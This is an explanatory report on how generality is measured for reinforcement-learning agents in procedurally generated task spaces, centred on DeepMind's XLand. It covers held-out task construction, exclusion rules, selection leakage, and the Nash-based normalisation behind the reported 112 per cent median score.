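# Measuring Generality in Procedurally Generated Task Spaces

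## What is measured, and the XLand example

Measuring generality in a procedurally generated task space means testing how well an artificial agent performs across a very large collection of computer-generated tasks, nearly all of which it has never met. Researchers train the agent on some tasks, hold out others, and treat its scores on the held-out tasks as evidence of how general its abilities are. The best-known case dates from July 2021, when DeepMind presented agents trained in XLand, a simulated 3D playground in which a program generates both the terrain and the rules of play. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) reported that the final agent obtained reward on every humanly solvable task in a held-out set, and described the agent as generally capable.

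A task in XLand can yield up to 900 points of reward, but an agent that collects a single point counts as having obtained reward. A held-out task may require something unlike anything in training, or it may combine familiar objects and relations in a way that training left out. A good score on the first kind suggests that the agent can handle demands it wasn't prepared for, while a good score on the second supports the narrower claim that it has learned the parts and can combine them.

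Researchers now make similar claims about agents built on language models. *Agent-World* (2026) describes a system that generates practice tasks of controllable difficulty for general-purpose agents, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that a model trained only on computer-terminal data also improved in three held-out domains. XLand is still a good example for studying the question because its developers published the full list of parts they use to build goals.

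### Reinforcement learning and held-out tasks

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward. The training algorithm then makes actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning, which this report covers, the policy is a neural network. An episode is one complete run of a task, and the return is the total reward over an episode.

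For years, researchers mostly tested reinforcement learning agents in the same environment they had trained in, such as an Atari game. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the resulting policies often perform badly on slightly altered versions of the environment, and some fail when only the random starting conditions change. Procedural generation addresses this problem by using a program, called the generator, to build levels or tasks from random numbers, so new ones are always available. In Procgen, a suite of video games from OpenAI, a number called the seed determines each level, and the standard protocol is to train on 200 levels of a game and then evaluate on its full range of levels. Evaluation is zero-shot when the agent gets no further training on the test task and no data from it in advance.

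A careful study divides its tasks into three sets. Training tasks change the network's weights. Researchers use scores on validation tasks to choose between agents and settings during the study, without training on those tasks. Test tasks measure the result. The distinction matters in XLand because it trained a population of agents side by side and regularly replaced weaker agents with copies of those that had done better on the validation tasks. This selection can favour agents that happen to suit the validation set, even though no agent trains on it.

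Procgen varies the levels within each game but keeps the game itself the same. XLand also varies the agent's goal, which is why "Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents" could discuss general capability at all.

### What an XLand task consists of

An XLand task combines a world, a game and a set of co-players.

The world is the starting layout, which consists of a walled rectangular arena, movable objects, and the players' starting positions and gadgets. The arena is built of tiles at different heights, with ramps between them. The objects are black, purple or yellow cubes, spheres, pyramids or slabs. Each player has either a freeze gadget, which fixes an object in place for five seconds, or a tagging gadget, which removes an object or another player for three seconds and then returns it to its starting position. Stooke and colleagues estimate that arenas of nine by nine tiles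 alone allow more than 10^16 usable layouts.

The game is the set of goals, one for each of up to three players. The co-players are the other players, and a fixed policy controls each of them during evaluation. For the agent, their behaviour is part of how its surroundings change, so every task can be treated as a single-player problem.

The three ingredients interact. Suppose the agent's goal is to hold a purple sphere or a yellow sphere, and one co-player has the same goal. In an open arena, the agent should walk to the nearer sphere. If walls hide both spheres along the way, it may need to remember where they were. If the co-player carries off the purple sphere, the yellow one becomes the better target. If the co-player tags on sight, it makes sense to stay hidden or tag first. A new task can therefore have the same goal as an old one but require quite different behaviour.

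### How goals and rewards work

Goals are logical formulas built from atomic predicates, which are statements about the physical state of the world that are true or false at a given moment. The predicates use four relations: near (within one metre, for a player 1.65 metres tall), on, see and hold. Applying these to nine of the objects, five floor colours, the agent and its opponent yields 212 predicates, and a goal may also use the negation of any of them. An option is a set of predicates that must all be true at the same time, and a goal consists of one or more alternative options.

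Take an example from the XLand paper, with four predicates:

- p1: the agent is holding a purple sphere
- p2: the agent is near a yellow sphere
- p3: the agent sees the opponent
- p4: the opponent is not holding the yellow sphere

The goal is (p1 and p2) or (p2 and p3 and p4). With 1 for true and 0 for false, the reward at each step is

reward = max[ min(p1, p2), min(p2, p3, p4) ]

The inner minimum is 1 only when every predicate in an option holds, and the outer maximum is 1 when at least one option is satisfied. An agent that stands beside the yellow sphere with the opponent in view satisfies the second option and receives a reward of 1. If the opponent then picks up the yellow sphere, p4 becomes false and the reward drops to 0, unless the agent is holding a purple sphere and so satisfies the first option.

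Familiar games fit the same notation. In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is "I see the opponent" and the hider's goal is "the opponent does not see me". In principle, the notation can express any logical combination of the predicates, but the evaluation games have at most three options per goal and three predicates per option. The notation cannot express a goal that requires one thing to happen and then another, because the reward depends only on the present state of the world.

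An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes at real-time speed. The agent earns one point for every step in which its goal holds, so the return measures how long it keeps the world in a rewarding state. An agent that needs 300 steps to reach such a state and then stays there scores 600.

The agent's policy receives a small first-person image, some readings about its movement and anything it is holding, its previous action, and its own goal. It does not receive the reward or the other players' goals. Training uses the reward to update the network's weights, but at test time the agent has to work out from the image whether it has succeeded. This makes the zero-shot test stricter, because the agent cannot try things until it sees that it has earned a reward.

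In another respect the test is easier than it sounds, because the agent does not need to interpret language. *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), DeepMind's public announcement of the work, describes the agent as receiving a "text description" of its goal. The network's actual input is a pair of numerical tables that specify the predicates, which option each belongs to and whether it is negated. A separate part of the network estimates how much reward each option would bring. Every held-out goal therefore reaches the agent in a format it has handled throughout training.

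### The scale of training and the difficulty filter

According to DeepMind, each agent in the fifth and final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks, which combined about 700,000 games with 4,000 worlds. This is about 220 million full episodes, or roughly 65 per task, and would take about 845 years in real time. Early in training, agents after the first generation learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous generation.

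Even so, training covered only a tiny share of the task space. With about 200 predicates and three options of three predicates each, Stooke and colleagues put the number of distinct two-player games above 10^37, so a game drawn at random is almost certainly new to the agent. But if the predicates were equally common and each training game contained only one, every predicate would still occur in about 3,300 games. The real distribution is surely less even, but the contrast between new games and familiar predicates explains why "never seen before" is such a weak description of an XLand game.

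Most randomly generated tasks make poor training material, being either hopeless for the agent at its current level or already easy. The system therefore tests each candidate task before using it. It runs ten episodes with the agent and ten with a control policy that chooses its actions at random, and accepts the task only if all of the following hold:

- the agent rarely achieves a high return, so there is something left to learn;
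- the agent reliably does better than the control policy, so its actions make a difference;
- the control policy does badly, so luck alone is not enough.

The XLand paper gives example thresholds. The filter could reject a task if random actions earn 5 points or more on average, if the agent fails to beat the control by at least 2 points in all ten episodes, or if the agent exceeds 450 points in any of them. The thresholds vary between agents and change during training, as the system copies those of successful agents with small random changes.

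Removing the filter cut performance by about 65 per cent on the held-out tasks where the agent was weakest. The filter also complicates the measurement, because the mix of training tasks shifts as the agent improves. In later generations, the mix moved towards more competitive games with stronger co-players. The held-out tasks therefore cannot be compared with a single fixed training distribution.

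### Three aims and the trouble with averages

Stooke and colleagues concede that general capability has no strict definition and set out three aims instead. An agent should fail completely on as few tasks as possible and be competent on as many as possible, and broad ability should count for more than narrow skill. These aims concern only abilities within the XLand task space, and DeepMind's announcement likewise describes the agents as starting to be generally capable "within this task space".

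Average reward over all tasks serves these aims badly, partly because tasks can have different reward scales. Suppose nine tasks allow at most 100 points each and a tenth allows 900. A specialist that earns all 900 points on the tenth task and none on the others averages 90, which is higher than the average of an agent that earns 80 points on every task.

Dividing each score by a reference value for the game, which XLand bases on the Nash equilibrium, solves the problem in that example, but averaging the normalised scores can still hide failures. Suppose one agent scores 0.80 on each of 1,000 tasks, while another scores 0.85 on 950 tasks and zero on the other 50. The second agent has the higher average, about 0.81, despite failing 50 tasks completely. Whether the higher average is worth those failures depends on how much weight one gives to failure, and averaging implicitly decides this by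 weighting every task equally. Equal weighting is hard to defend in a generated set, because the number of tasks of a given type reflects how the generator samples them and is a poor guide to their importance.

Judging an agent by its worst task, the other extreme, would give every agent a score of zero if even one task were impossible, regardless of improvement on other tasks. The authors conclude that no single number can capture the three aims. If one agent has fewer failures and another has more high scores, the aims do not determine which is better.

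### AdA: the same environment with hidden rules

Two years later, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli et al., 2023) introduced AdA (Adaptive Agent), which DeepMind trained in a revised version of XLand. The main addition to the environment is the production rule. When its condition holds, for example when a yellow sphere is near a black cube, the objects involved disappear and others may take their place. Some or all of a rule may be hidden from the agent, which then has to discover it by experiment. To make this possible, an episode can include several trials of the same task (one to six in training). The environment resets after each trial, but the agent keeps its memory. Goals became simpler in exchange. Each is a single relation or its negation, without "and" or "or", and none involves floors.

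Bauer and colleagues define zero-shot performance as the agent's score when it gets only one trial, and adaptation as the improvement from further trials. Their zero-shot figures are not directly comparable with the 2021 figures. AdA's network receives the previous step's reward as an input, so the agent can tell when it has succeeded. However, a hidden rule may make a task unsolvable on the first trial except by luck, in which case a low score on that trial does not prove poor generalisation.

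### The steps of the measurement

To judge a claim of general capability in an environment like XLand, an evaluator has to:

1. choose the held-out tasks and keep them out of training;
2. run the trained agent on each of them, with no further changes to its weights, and record the raw reward;
3. divide the raw reward by a normaliser, so that different games become comparable;
4. summarise the normalised scores without hiding the failures, and compare agents on that basis;
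5. count the tasks on which the agent obtains any reward at all;
6. measure how far the held-out games lie from the games used in training;
7. try the agent on hand-authored tasks, including some that the generator cannot produce;
8. check whether a high score comes from pursuing the given goal or from behaviour that would have earned reward anyway.

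## Choosing the held-out tasks and keeping them out of training

In a generated task space, the same program can supply both the training tasks and the held-out tasks, so evaluators have to decide what will separate them, and that decision limits what they can conclude from a good score. For XLand, Stooke and colleagues combined a set of worlds, a set of games and a small group of co-players into test tasks, and made the training generator discard anything that matched.

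### Building XLand's test set

The worlds came from a separate training run, in which an agent practised a single-player goal, getting near a yellow cube, in a changing set of worlds. The set began with one open room. At regular intervals, the program picked a world from the set, altered a copy slightly and had the agent play the copy for 100 episodes. The copy joined the set if the agent earned reward in at least one but fewer than half of those episodes. The program removed worlds that stopped meeting this condition. As the agent got better at finding its way, the set came to include worlds with long paths, forks, narrow walkways and hidden goal objects.

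Stooke and colleagues saved the contents of the set throughout the run and then sampled evaluation worlds evenly by creation time, so that early, simple worlds appear alongside late, difficult ones. They mirrored some worlds at random, moved the objects, and added worlds with two features that had rarely appeared, single central islands and door-like bottlenecks. Each evaluation world contains exactly twelve objects, one for each combination of colour and shape. The resulting difficulty scale measures navigation, based on how hard one agent found it to reach one object, so a flat, open room counts as easy even if two players have to compete for a single sphere.

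The evaluation games have two or three players. Each goal has at most three options, each with at most three predicates, and all the goals in a game together use at most six different predicates, which keeps the games simple enough for a person to understand quickly. Within these limits, the researchers controlled the games' competitiveness and balance.

To calculate these measures, one goes through every combination of true and false predicates and notes which players it rewards. Among the combinations that reward at least one player, competitiveness is the share that reward only some players, and cooperativeness is the share that reward all of them. Balance is the highest cooperativeness reachable by recolouring the objects in the players' goals. The reasoning is that two goals that differ only in colour should be about equally hard.

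Take two predicates:

- p: the yellow cube is near the black pyramid
- q: the purple cube is near the black pyramid

In game A, player 1's goal is p and player 2's goal is q. In game B, player 1's goal is "p and not q" and player 2's goal is "q and not p".

| True predicates | Rewarded in game A | Rewarded in game B |
|---|---|---|
| neither | nobody | nobody |
| p only | player 1 | player 1 |
| q only | player 2 | player 2 |
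| both | both players | nobody |

In game A, three combinations reward somebody and two of them reward only one player, so competitiveness is 2/3. In game B, every combination that rewards anyone rewards only one player, so competitiveness is 1. Both games have a balance of 1, because swapping yellow and purple in player 2's goal turns it into player 1's goal, and the two players would then always score together. Hide and seek is also fully competitive. But no change of colours turns the seeker's goal into the hider's, and Stooke and colleagues classify the game as imbalanced.

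When the researchers filled in goals at random for 1,000 games, they never got extreme values of competitiveness or balance, and the two properties were strongly correlated. To cover the properties better, they wrote a search procedure that starts from a random game and repeatedly makes whichever small change to one goal brings the game closest to the desired competitiveness and balance. A change might negate a predicate or copy an option from the other player. The search stops when the game has the desired values, when no change helps, or after a fixed number of steps. The procedure makes ten attempts and keeps the closest result. The researchers could then include equal numbers of games from each range of competitiveness and balance and, within each range, equal numbers for each goal size.

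They also removed trivial games, in which the evaluated agent's goal is true in every combination or in none. For example, "see a purple sphere or do not see a purple sphere" gives reward at every step, so every policy is optimal. Because this check is purely logical, it cannot detect goals that are logically consistent but physically impossible. Some impossible tasks reached the test set, and the researchers identified them only after seeing the results.

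Seven fixed policies serve as co-players in the test set. One never moves, one acts at random, and the other five are agents from earlier phases of the project, trained on simpler versions or limited parts of the evaluation space. The researchers combined each of 1,678 world-game pairs with all seven policies, which gives 11,746 test tasks. The number of independent challenges is much smaller, because an agent that cannot reach an object in a given arena will probably fail in most of the seven versions.

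The validation set has 2,900 world-game pairs, built in the same way. Its co-players are the motionless policy, the random policy and one agent from each completed generation of training. The other five test co-players appear in neither validation nor training, and they account for 8,390 of the 11,746 test tasks. In those tasks, the agent faces an unfamiliar player as well as a new game and world.

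### The exclusion rule

In their main text, Stooke and colleagues write that they held out all games and worlds "within a certain distance" of the test set. This suggests a buffer zone around each test task. The appendix they cite for the details describes a narrower rule, with no distance threshold:

1. They created a single set of games in which no two were equivalent, even after recolouring, and split it between test and validation.
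2. During training, the generator rejects any game that is equivalent to a test or validation game, again counting recoloured copies as matches.
3. They likewise created a set of unique worlds, split it, and made the generator reject matching worlds.
4. Within each of the two sets, they paired worlds and games at random.

Two games are equivalent if they reward the same players in the same circumstances, even if their formulas differ. A recolouring can rearrange the three colours separately for cubes, spheres and pyramids, so a game has up to 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 coloured versions. XLand has a measure of distance between games, but this rule uses only the case where the distance is zero.

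For large games, the rule makes almost no difference. The test and validation sets contain at most 1,678 + 2,900 = 4,578 games, which rule out about a million games once all the coloured versions are counted. There are more than 10^37 two-player games with three options of three predicates per goal. If all 700,000 training games were of this size and the generator drew them evenly, the expected number of matches without any rule would be at most

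700,000 × 1,000,000 / 10^37 = 7 × 10^-26

But the rule is essential for small games, and the test set has many of them because the researchers sampled evenly over size. The 212 predicates and their negations give 424 possible single-predicate goals, and so about 180,000 two-player games in which each player has one such goal. If one training game in nine were this small, or about 78,000 games, a particular test game of this size would have a 35 per cent chance of appearing in training by accident. The game "hold the yellow sphere" against "be near the yellow pyramid" has nine coloured versions, and the chance that at least one of them appeared in training would be about 98 per cent.

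It also has a gap, because it compares whole games while the agent sees only its own goal. A training game can give the agent the same goal as a test game and still pass if the co-player's goal is different. Under the same assumption, each of the 424 one-predicate goals would occur in about 180 training games. The researchers kept hide and seek out of training, for example, but they point out that their agents did play games where the goal was to see the other player while the other player was after something else. At test time, the seeker receives a goal it has practised many times, and the new element is an opponent trying to stay out of sight.

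There are more than 10^18 of the largest goals, so when the agent is given one, its own goal will almost always be new too. The predicates in that goal are still familiar, because the exclusion rule doesn't exclude any of them. The held-out games therefore recombine parts that can all occur in training.

Chance matches are just as unlikely for worlds, since there are 4,000 training worlds and more than 10^16 possible layouts. Near-copies are more likely, because the evolutionary run made each new world by altering an old one and the training worlds came from a similar process. A training arena could therefore differ from a test arena by only a few tiles and still pass the check. It's unclear how much this would help an agent, since the researchers also found that changing a few tiles can considerably alter the routes through an arena.

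### What to hold out

XLand holds out games, worlds and most of its test co-players. An evaluator could also hold out less or more.

| Held out | What the agent may already have practised | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | the same game on other levels | the agent has learned more than individual levels |
| Layouts | the same goals and rules in other arenas | the agent can find its way in new surroundings |
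| Games or rules | all the parts, in other combinations | the agent can recombine familiar parts |
| Predicates | the same relations and objects, in other pairings | the agent understands relations and objects separately |
| The whole generator | the controls, the physics and the format of goals | the agent can handle tasks from outside its training distribution |

Holding out seeds takes little effort and suits a narrow question, such as whether an agent has memorised its levels. Holding out layouts tests navigation and memory while the goals stay the same, so a failure is easy to trace. Holding out games or rules still lets evaluators generate thousands of test tasks and compare agents on many types of task, but the result can only support a claim about recombination.

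Holding out predicates would be a stronger test, and XLand's design would allow it in part. The agent's network receives each predicate as five codes, one for the relation and one each for the colour and shape of the two things it relates. An evaluator could remove every training goal that contains "the purple cube is near the yellow sphere" and still leave the agent plenty of practice with "near", purple cubes and yellow spheres. Removing every goal that uses "near" would be unfair in a zero-shot test, because the agent would have no way to find out what the unfamiliar code meant.

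Held-out tasks can differ even more from the training tasks if they come from a new generator or are designed by people. XLand has 42 hand-authored tasks for this purpose. Such sets tend to be small, though, and when an agent fails, it can be hard to tell which of the many differences from training was responsible.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes 1,000 test tasks for AdA, drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks but with terrain that the agent never saw in training. Rejection sampling also keeps every test game (a goal together with its production rules) out of the training set. The paper doesn't mention excluding recoloured copies, so a test game with yellow and purple exchanged might have been used in training. The goals are certainly familiar, since AdA's one-relation format allows only a few hundred and the larger training pool has 500,000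 games. On average, each goal would recur in something like a thousand of them. A test game is therefore new mainly in its rules for producing the required objects.

AdA's results suggest that an agent that has met all the parts of a task in training doesn't automatically learn to handle new combinations of them. Its developers trained models of the same size on two pools of tasks, one with 50,000 games and 4,000 worlds, the other with 500,000 games and 50,000 worlds. The smaller pool must have contained every relation and object many times over, but the agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on the test tasks, especially the harder ones. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra games or worlds made the difference, since both increased together.

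*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) leaves users to decide how to split tasks into training and test sets. This open-source environment transfers AdA's system of goals and production rules to a two-dimensional grid and runs fast enough for laboratories with modest resources. Each task is a ruleset, which consists of a goal, the production rules and the initial objects. The developers generated collections of one million unique rulesets at four levels of diversity, plus collections of three million for the two most diverse levels, and supplied a function that splits a collection into training and test sets. The starting positions of the objects change at every reset, so they vary the tasks but don't separate the training set from the test set.

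Splitting these rulesets at random guarantees only new combinations of goals, rules and objects in the test set. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026), which builds its benchmarks on XLand-MiniGrid, lists 13 types of goal, 10 types of rule and 70 objects. If the generator samples goal types evenly, a million rulesets contain each type about 77,000 times, so any plausible random split would include every type in training. A stricter split would reserve all rulesets with a certain type of goal for testing. This would be easy because XLand-MiniGrid stores each goal and rule as a list of numbers that begins with its type. The test would also be fairer than in XLand, because XLand-MiniGrid normally hides the goal and rules from the agent. The agent has to discover what earns reward whether or not the goal is familiar, so it isn't given a meaningless code for an unfamiliar goal.

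Without an official split, studies that use the same collections may test different things. *No Regrets* (2024), which compares ways of choosing training tasks, uses the most diverse three-million collection, and the goal is a high return on a held-out set of rulesets. *ARM-FM* (2025) measures performance on the first 1,000 tasks of a medium-diversity collection, which others can easily reproduce. "Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration" keeps the starting layout fixed while the agent works on a task, so the agent can benefit from remembering where things are. According to Nikulin and colleagues, each more diverse collection also includes tasks from the less diverse ones, so training on one collection and testing on another could involve some of the same tasks unless the evaluator removes duplicates.

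### Even sampling and coverage

The evaluator also has to decide how often each type of task should appear in the test set. AdA's test set follows the generator's own frequencies. This makes the result easy to interpret, because it estimates performance on the agent's training distribution, before any curriculum selects from it. But a random sample can miss rare types. If one task in a thousand is of a certain type, a random sample of 1,000 tasks has a 37 per cent chance of containing none.

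XLand's even sampling prevents this, but the average score then depends on a mixture of games that the researchers chose. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 on most games and 0.3 on fully competitive ones. Its average is just below 0.9 if one test game in a thousand is fully competitive, and 0.78 if one in five is. Neither average is more correct, because no natural population of XLand games exists. The best remedy is to also publish scores for each type of game. Stooke and colleagues did this for competitiveness, the number of options and other properties.

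Sampling tasks evenly requires a list of features to sample over, and a large test set may neglect features missing from it. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents*, made such a list for agents that operate ordinary desktop software. They began with 100 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark and had a language model rewrite each over four rounds to make the set harder and broader. They counted an operation in a particular program as covered if at least one task required it. The number of covered operations rose from 127 in the original tasks to 464 in the fourth round.

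This kind of count also shows what is missing. Over the same rounds, the share of feature categories with at least one task rose from 12.9 to 27.5 per cent, so nearly three quarters of the categories still had none. The figure of 10^37 possible games doesn't show what is missing from XLand. The list of XLand's 212 predicates could be used for a comparable count of how often each predicate occurs in the training games and in the test games.

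### Solvable tasks and valid results

A test task that nobody can solve lowers every agent's score and provides no information about any of them. The surest way to avoid this is to build the solution into the task. The generators for AdA and XLand-MiniGrid both start from the goal and add production rules that lead to the objects it requires. For example, if the goal requires a red circle, a rule may produce one from a blue pyramid and a purple square, which the generator then places in the world or makes obtainable through further rules. Both generators also add dead-end rules that use up necessary objects. An agent that triggers one may make the task unsolvable for the rest of the trial, but the failure is fair because a solution existed at the start.

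One can also compute a task's solution after generating the task. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that XLand-MiniGrid's simulator has access to the goal and rules of every ruleset, so a program can work out the exact sequence of subgoals that solves it. The study uses these sequences for training, but an evaluator could use them to check a test set and sort its tasks by solution length.

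XLand has a weaker safeguard. Its generator can adjust a world so that all the players, objects and floors named in a game are present and exposed in the playable area. The agent may still be unable to bring about the required relation between them, for example when the goal depends on what a co-player does.

Tasks in desktop software are harder to check because their outcomes depend on the state of a complex program. Wang and colleagues check each rewritten task in several ways before using it. They reject it if it would probably take more than 85 per cent of the 50 steps an agent is allowed. One language-model agent writes the program that scores the task, and a second constructs a correct final state without seeing the first agent's work. The scoring program must distinguish this final state from the starting state. Each agent then reviews the other's work for missing requirements and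 wrong values.

These checks reduce errors but don't eliminate them. When people judged 400 runs by one of the agents, Kimi-K2.6, they agreed with the scoring programs on 84 per cent of them. At that rate of agreement, a small difference between two agents could come from the scoring, particularly if the agents tend to fail in different ways.

Wang and colleagues also screen results after the fact. When diagnosing individual agents, they count a run as evidence only if it is a valid pass, partial success or failure. They exclude runs with a faulty setup or scoring program and runs distorted by some other factor. They also exclude runs that scored zero after using all 50 steps, because such a run may show only that time ran out. But removing these zeros could inflate the average of an agent that tends to wander until the limit. Their main benchmark scores avoid the problem by averaging over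 the same 100 tasks for every agent. XLand's scores do not make these distinctions, so a zero may mean that the agent lacked the ability, ran out of time or faced an impossible task.

### Leakage through selection

XLand used validation scores to choose which agents to replace with copies of better ones. After an initial period, it compared the agents in a population every 100 million steps, which gave almost 2,000 opportunities for replacement over 200 billion steps. In the later generations, it replaced an agent if another did at least as well at three points in the distribution of validation scores and was more than 1 per cent better overall. The copy received the better agent's current training tasks as well as its weights, so validation scores also helped to determine what the agents trained on.

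Agents were selected through many comparisons on the same 2,900 world-game pairs, so part of their improvement on the validation set may be luck. Validation scores from different generations are also not directly comparable, because new co-players join the set between generations. For both reasons, Stooke and colleagues report their main results on the test set, which stayed fixed and shares no game, world or trained co-player with the validation set. An agent that had only become better at beating its predecessors would improve little on the test set.

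The researchers built the test set in the same way as the set used for selection, so selection also favours agents that suit the typical test games. This is harmless if the claim is about games of that kind, but a high test score is weak evidence about games from a different generator.

Selection affected a more prominent result for AdA, its comparison with human players. AdA's developers chose the training settings for their best agent by its performance on hand-authored tasks, and the comparison uses 30 of these tasks. The agent never trained on them, but using them for validation may have slightly biased the comparison in AdA's favour. The effect is probably small, as the developers report that they did little tuning. The 1,000 generated test tasks are less open to this bias.

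Selection can also work in the opposite direction, when researchers adapt the tasks to the agents. Wang and colleagues used the results of three models, Kimi-K2.6, Seed-2.1-Pro and Gemini-3.5-Flash, to decide how to rewrite their tasks. This could have produced tasks that exploit the weaknesses of those three models. As a check, they also tested Qwen-3.7-Plus and GPT-5.5, whose results had not influenced the rewriting.

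After the first round of rewriting, the tasks became harder by about the same amount for the three models that had shaped them as for the two that had not. Between the first and fourth rounds, the three lost 11 to 17 points and the other two lost 13 and 12. Measured from the original tasks to the fourth round, the three lost more, 31 to 35 points compared with 27 and 24. This gap may not reflect a bias against them, because it arose entirely in the first round, when the scoring method also changed, and the three had started from higher scores.

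## Making rewards from different games comparable

Every XLand game counts rewarding steps out of 900, but even an ideal player could collect more reward in some games than in others. A plain average of rewards across games can therefore give the same credit to a poor result and a strong one. For example, 400 points is a poor result if an agent only has to stand beside a sphere a few paces away. The same score is a strong result against an equally good opponent if only one of the two players can satisfy its goal at any moment, because two such players average at most 450 points each.

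The problem is worse when tasks use different scoring systems. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Atari game Skiing, in which agents score below −10,000, far outside the range of the other games. An average over raw Atari scores would depend heavily on Skiing.

Dividing each reward by the highest possible reward in that game would solve this, but nobody knows what that maximum is. A best achievable average exists once the world, the game and the co-players are fixed, but finding it would require the best policy for choosing among 2,100 possible actions at each of 900 steps, in a physical simulation that the player sees only through a small first-person image. Training a specialist for the game gives only a lower bound, since longer training might produce a better score. The structure of the goals helps a little, because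 adding an option to a goal can never lower the best score, but it doesn't give the score itself.

Stooke and colleagues note that all the reference scores would ideally come from a single policy that is optimal across the entire task space, but this policy would be even harder to find than a separate optimum for each game. They settle for a separate reference for each game, and use the best mixture of policies they already have in place of the unknown optimal policy.

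### XLand's normaliser

The calculation starts from a reference population, written Π, which is a set of existing policies. With π for the policy under evaluation, g for its goal and R for its reward, the formulas are:

perf(π | g, Π) = min over co-players of [ average of R over worlds ]

norm(g | Π) = max over policies π of perf(π | g, Π)

normalised score = perf(π | g, Π) / norm(g | Π)

The first formula gives the average reward that π is guaranteed when its co-players are as unhelpful as the population allows. The second gives the normaliser, which is the highest reward that the population can guarantee under the same conditions. The third divides the first by the second.

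Both the minimum and the maximum are taken over mixtures as well as single policies. A mixture is a lottery over policies, such as "play A one third of the time and B two thirds of the time", and its reward is the weighted average of the policies' rewards. When both sides use their best mixtures, neither can do better by changing only its own mixture, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The normaliser equals the reward at this equilibrium, called the Nash value.

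As printed, the first formula also takes the minimum over the co-players' goals. The surrounding text instead describes one normaliser per game, with those goals already given. The example below follows the text's description, and all its numbers are illustrative.

Suppose the population contains two agents, A and B, and two co-players, X and Y.

| Policy | Reward against X | Reward against Y | Guaranteed reward |
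|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| A one third of the time, B two thirds | 166.7 | 166.7 | 166.7 |

To find the best mixture, let p be the share of episodes in which A plays. The mixture earns 100 + 200p against X and 200 − 100p against Y. Raising p increases the first reward and decreases the second, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at p = 1/3. The normaliser is therefore 166.7. No other mixture can guarantee more, because A and B both earn 166.7 against a co-player that is X one third of the time and Y two thirds of the time.

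A and B can each guarantee only 100 points alone, so each has a normalised score of 100 / 166.7 = 0.60. The normaliser is higher than 100 because it is based on a mixture of the two agents, which have complementary strengths. A single agent scores 1 only if it can guarantee as many points as the mixture.

A new agent, C, earns 250 points against X and 190 against Y. It can guarantee 190 points, so its score is 190 / 166.7 = 1.14.

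If C then joins the reference population, the best mixture becomes B three eighths of the time and C five eighths. This earns 193.75 points against either co-player, so the normaliser rises to 193.75. Although none of the three agents has changed its behaviour, C's score falls to 190 / 193.75 = 0.98, and the scores of A and B fall from 0.60 to 0.52.

In cooperative games, taking the minimum over co-players selects the least helpful one. If two players must bring objects together, this may be a policy that never moves. The normalised score then measures how well the agent copes with a useless partner and is weak evidence of how well it works with a capable one.

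### How the median could reach 112 per cent

XLand's final agent had a median normalised score of 112 per cent on the test set, although Stooke and colleagues write the score as a number between 0 and 1. A possible explanation is that the final agent, like agent C before it joined, is outside the reference population. The upper limit of 1 holds only for members of that population, because the normaliser is the highest reward that any of them can guarantee. On the test set, the population consists of the seven fixed policies that also serve as co-players, so the final agent can score above 1.

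On half of the test games, the agent's guaranteed reward was at least 1.12 times what the best mixture of the older policies in the reference population could guarantee. This figure does not compare the agent with an optimal player or a human. If the agent had been part of the reference population, the same behaviour would have given a median score of at most 100 per cent.

The significance of 112 per cent depends on how strong the seven policies are, and an earlier agent's results give some indication of that. The first two generations trained with self reward-play, which encourages exploration by giving the agent one point whenever its goal switches from unsatisfied to satisfied or back again. An agent that had just satisfied its goal could earn more only by undoing its success, whereas ordinary XLand reward favours keeping the goal satisfied. Even so, the best second-generation agent had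 a median of 79 per cent on the test set.

This suggests that the reference policies were far from optimal on a typical test game. Suppose an agent first satisfies its goal after 100 steps, then leaves it unsatisfied for half of the remaining time. It collects about 400 points, while an agent that stayed put would collect 800. If 400 points gave a score of 0.79, the reference mixture could guarantee only about 506 of the 800 points. This is an inference with invented numbers, and there could be other explanations, since some goals are slow to undo and others hold for much of the episode whatever the agent does. The reference policies also weren't weak on every game. On a tenth of the games, the second-generation agent reached 23 per cent of the reference score or less.

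The final agent's normalised scores tended to be higher on games that were more competitive, had more predicates in the goal, or required more relations to change before any reward was possible. Stooke and colleagues conclude that the agent had improved most, relative to the reference policies, in the most challenging parts of the game space. But some of those policies had trained only on simpler tasks, such as single-predicate games, and probably do worst on complex goals. That would make the normaliser small and so raise the agent's normalised score. The normalised scores alone can't show how much of the pattern comes from a strong agent and how much from weak reference policies.

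Small denominators can distort any such ratio. In a separate experiment, Stooke and colleagues trained the final agent further on some of the hand-authored tasks and report an average improvement of 340 per cent. As a share of the 900-point maximum, the average score roughly doubled, from 39 to 77 per cent. The larger figure presumably averages the relative gains on individual tasks, so an increase from 10 points to 200 on one task would count as a gain of 1,900 per cent. A median is less sensitive than an average to a few such cases, but it is also distorted if the reference score is very low on most games.

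### A moving standard for training and a fixed one for testing

On the validation set, the best agent of each generation joined both the reference population and the co-players, so the normaliser changed with each generation. The initial standard must have been very low, since the motionless and random policies can guarantee little reward on most games. This did limited harm because the first two generations were selected by participation, the share of tasks with any reward. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change whether a reward is above zero. Selection by normalised score began with the third generation, when the population included the best agents of the first two.

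The test normaliser stayed fixed so that generations could be compared. If its population had changed between the second and fifth generations, the rise from 79 to 112 per cent would have reflected changes in both the agents and the normaliser.

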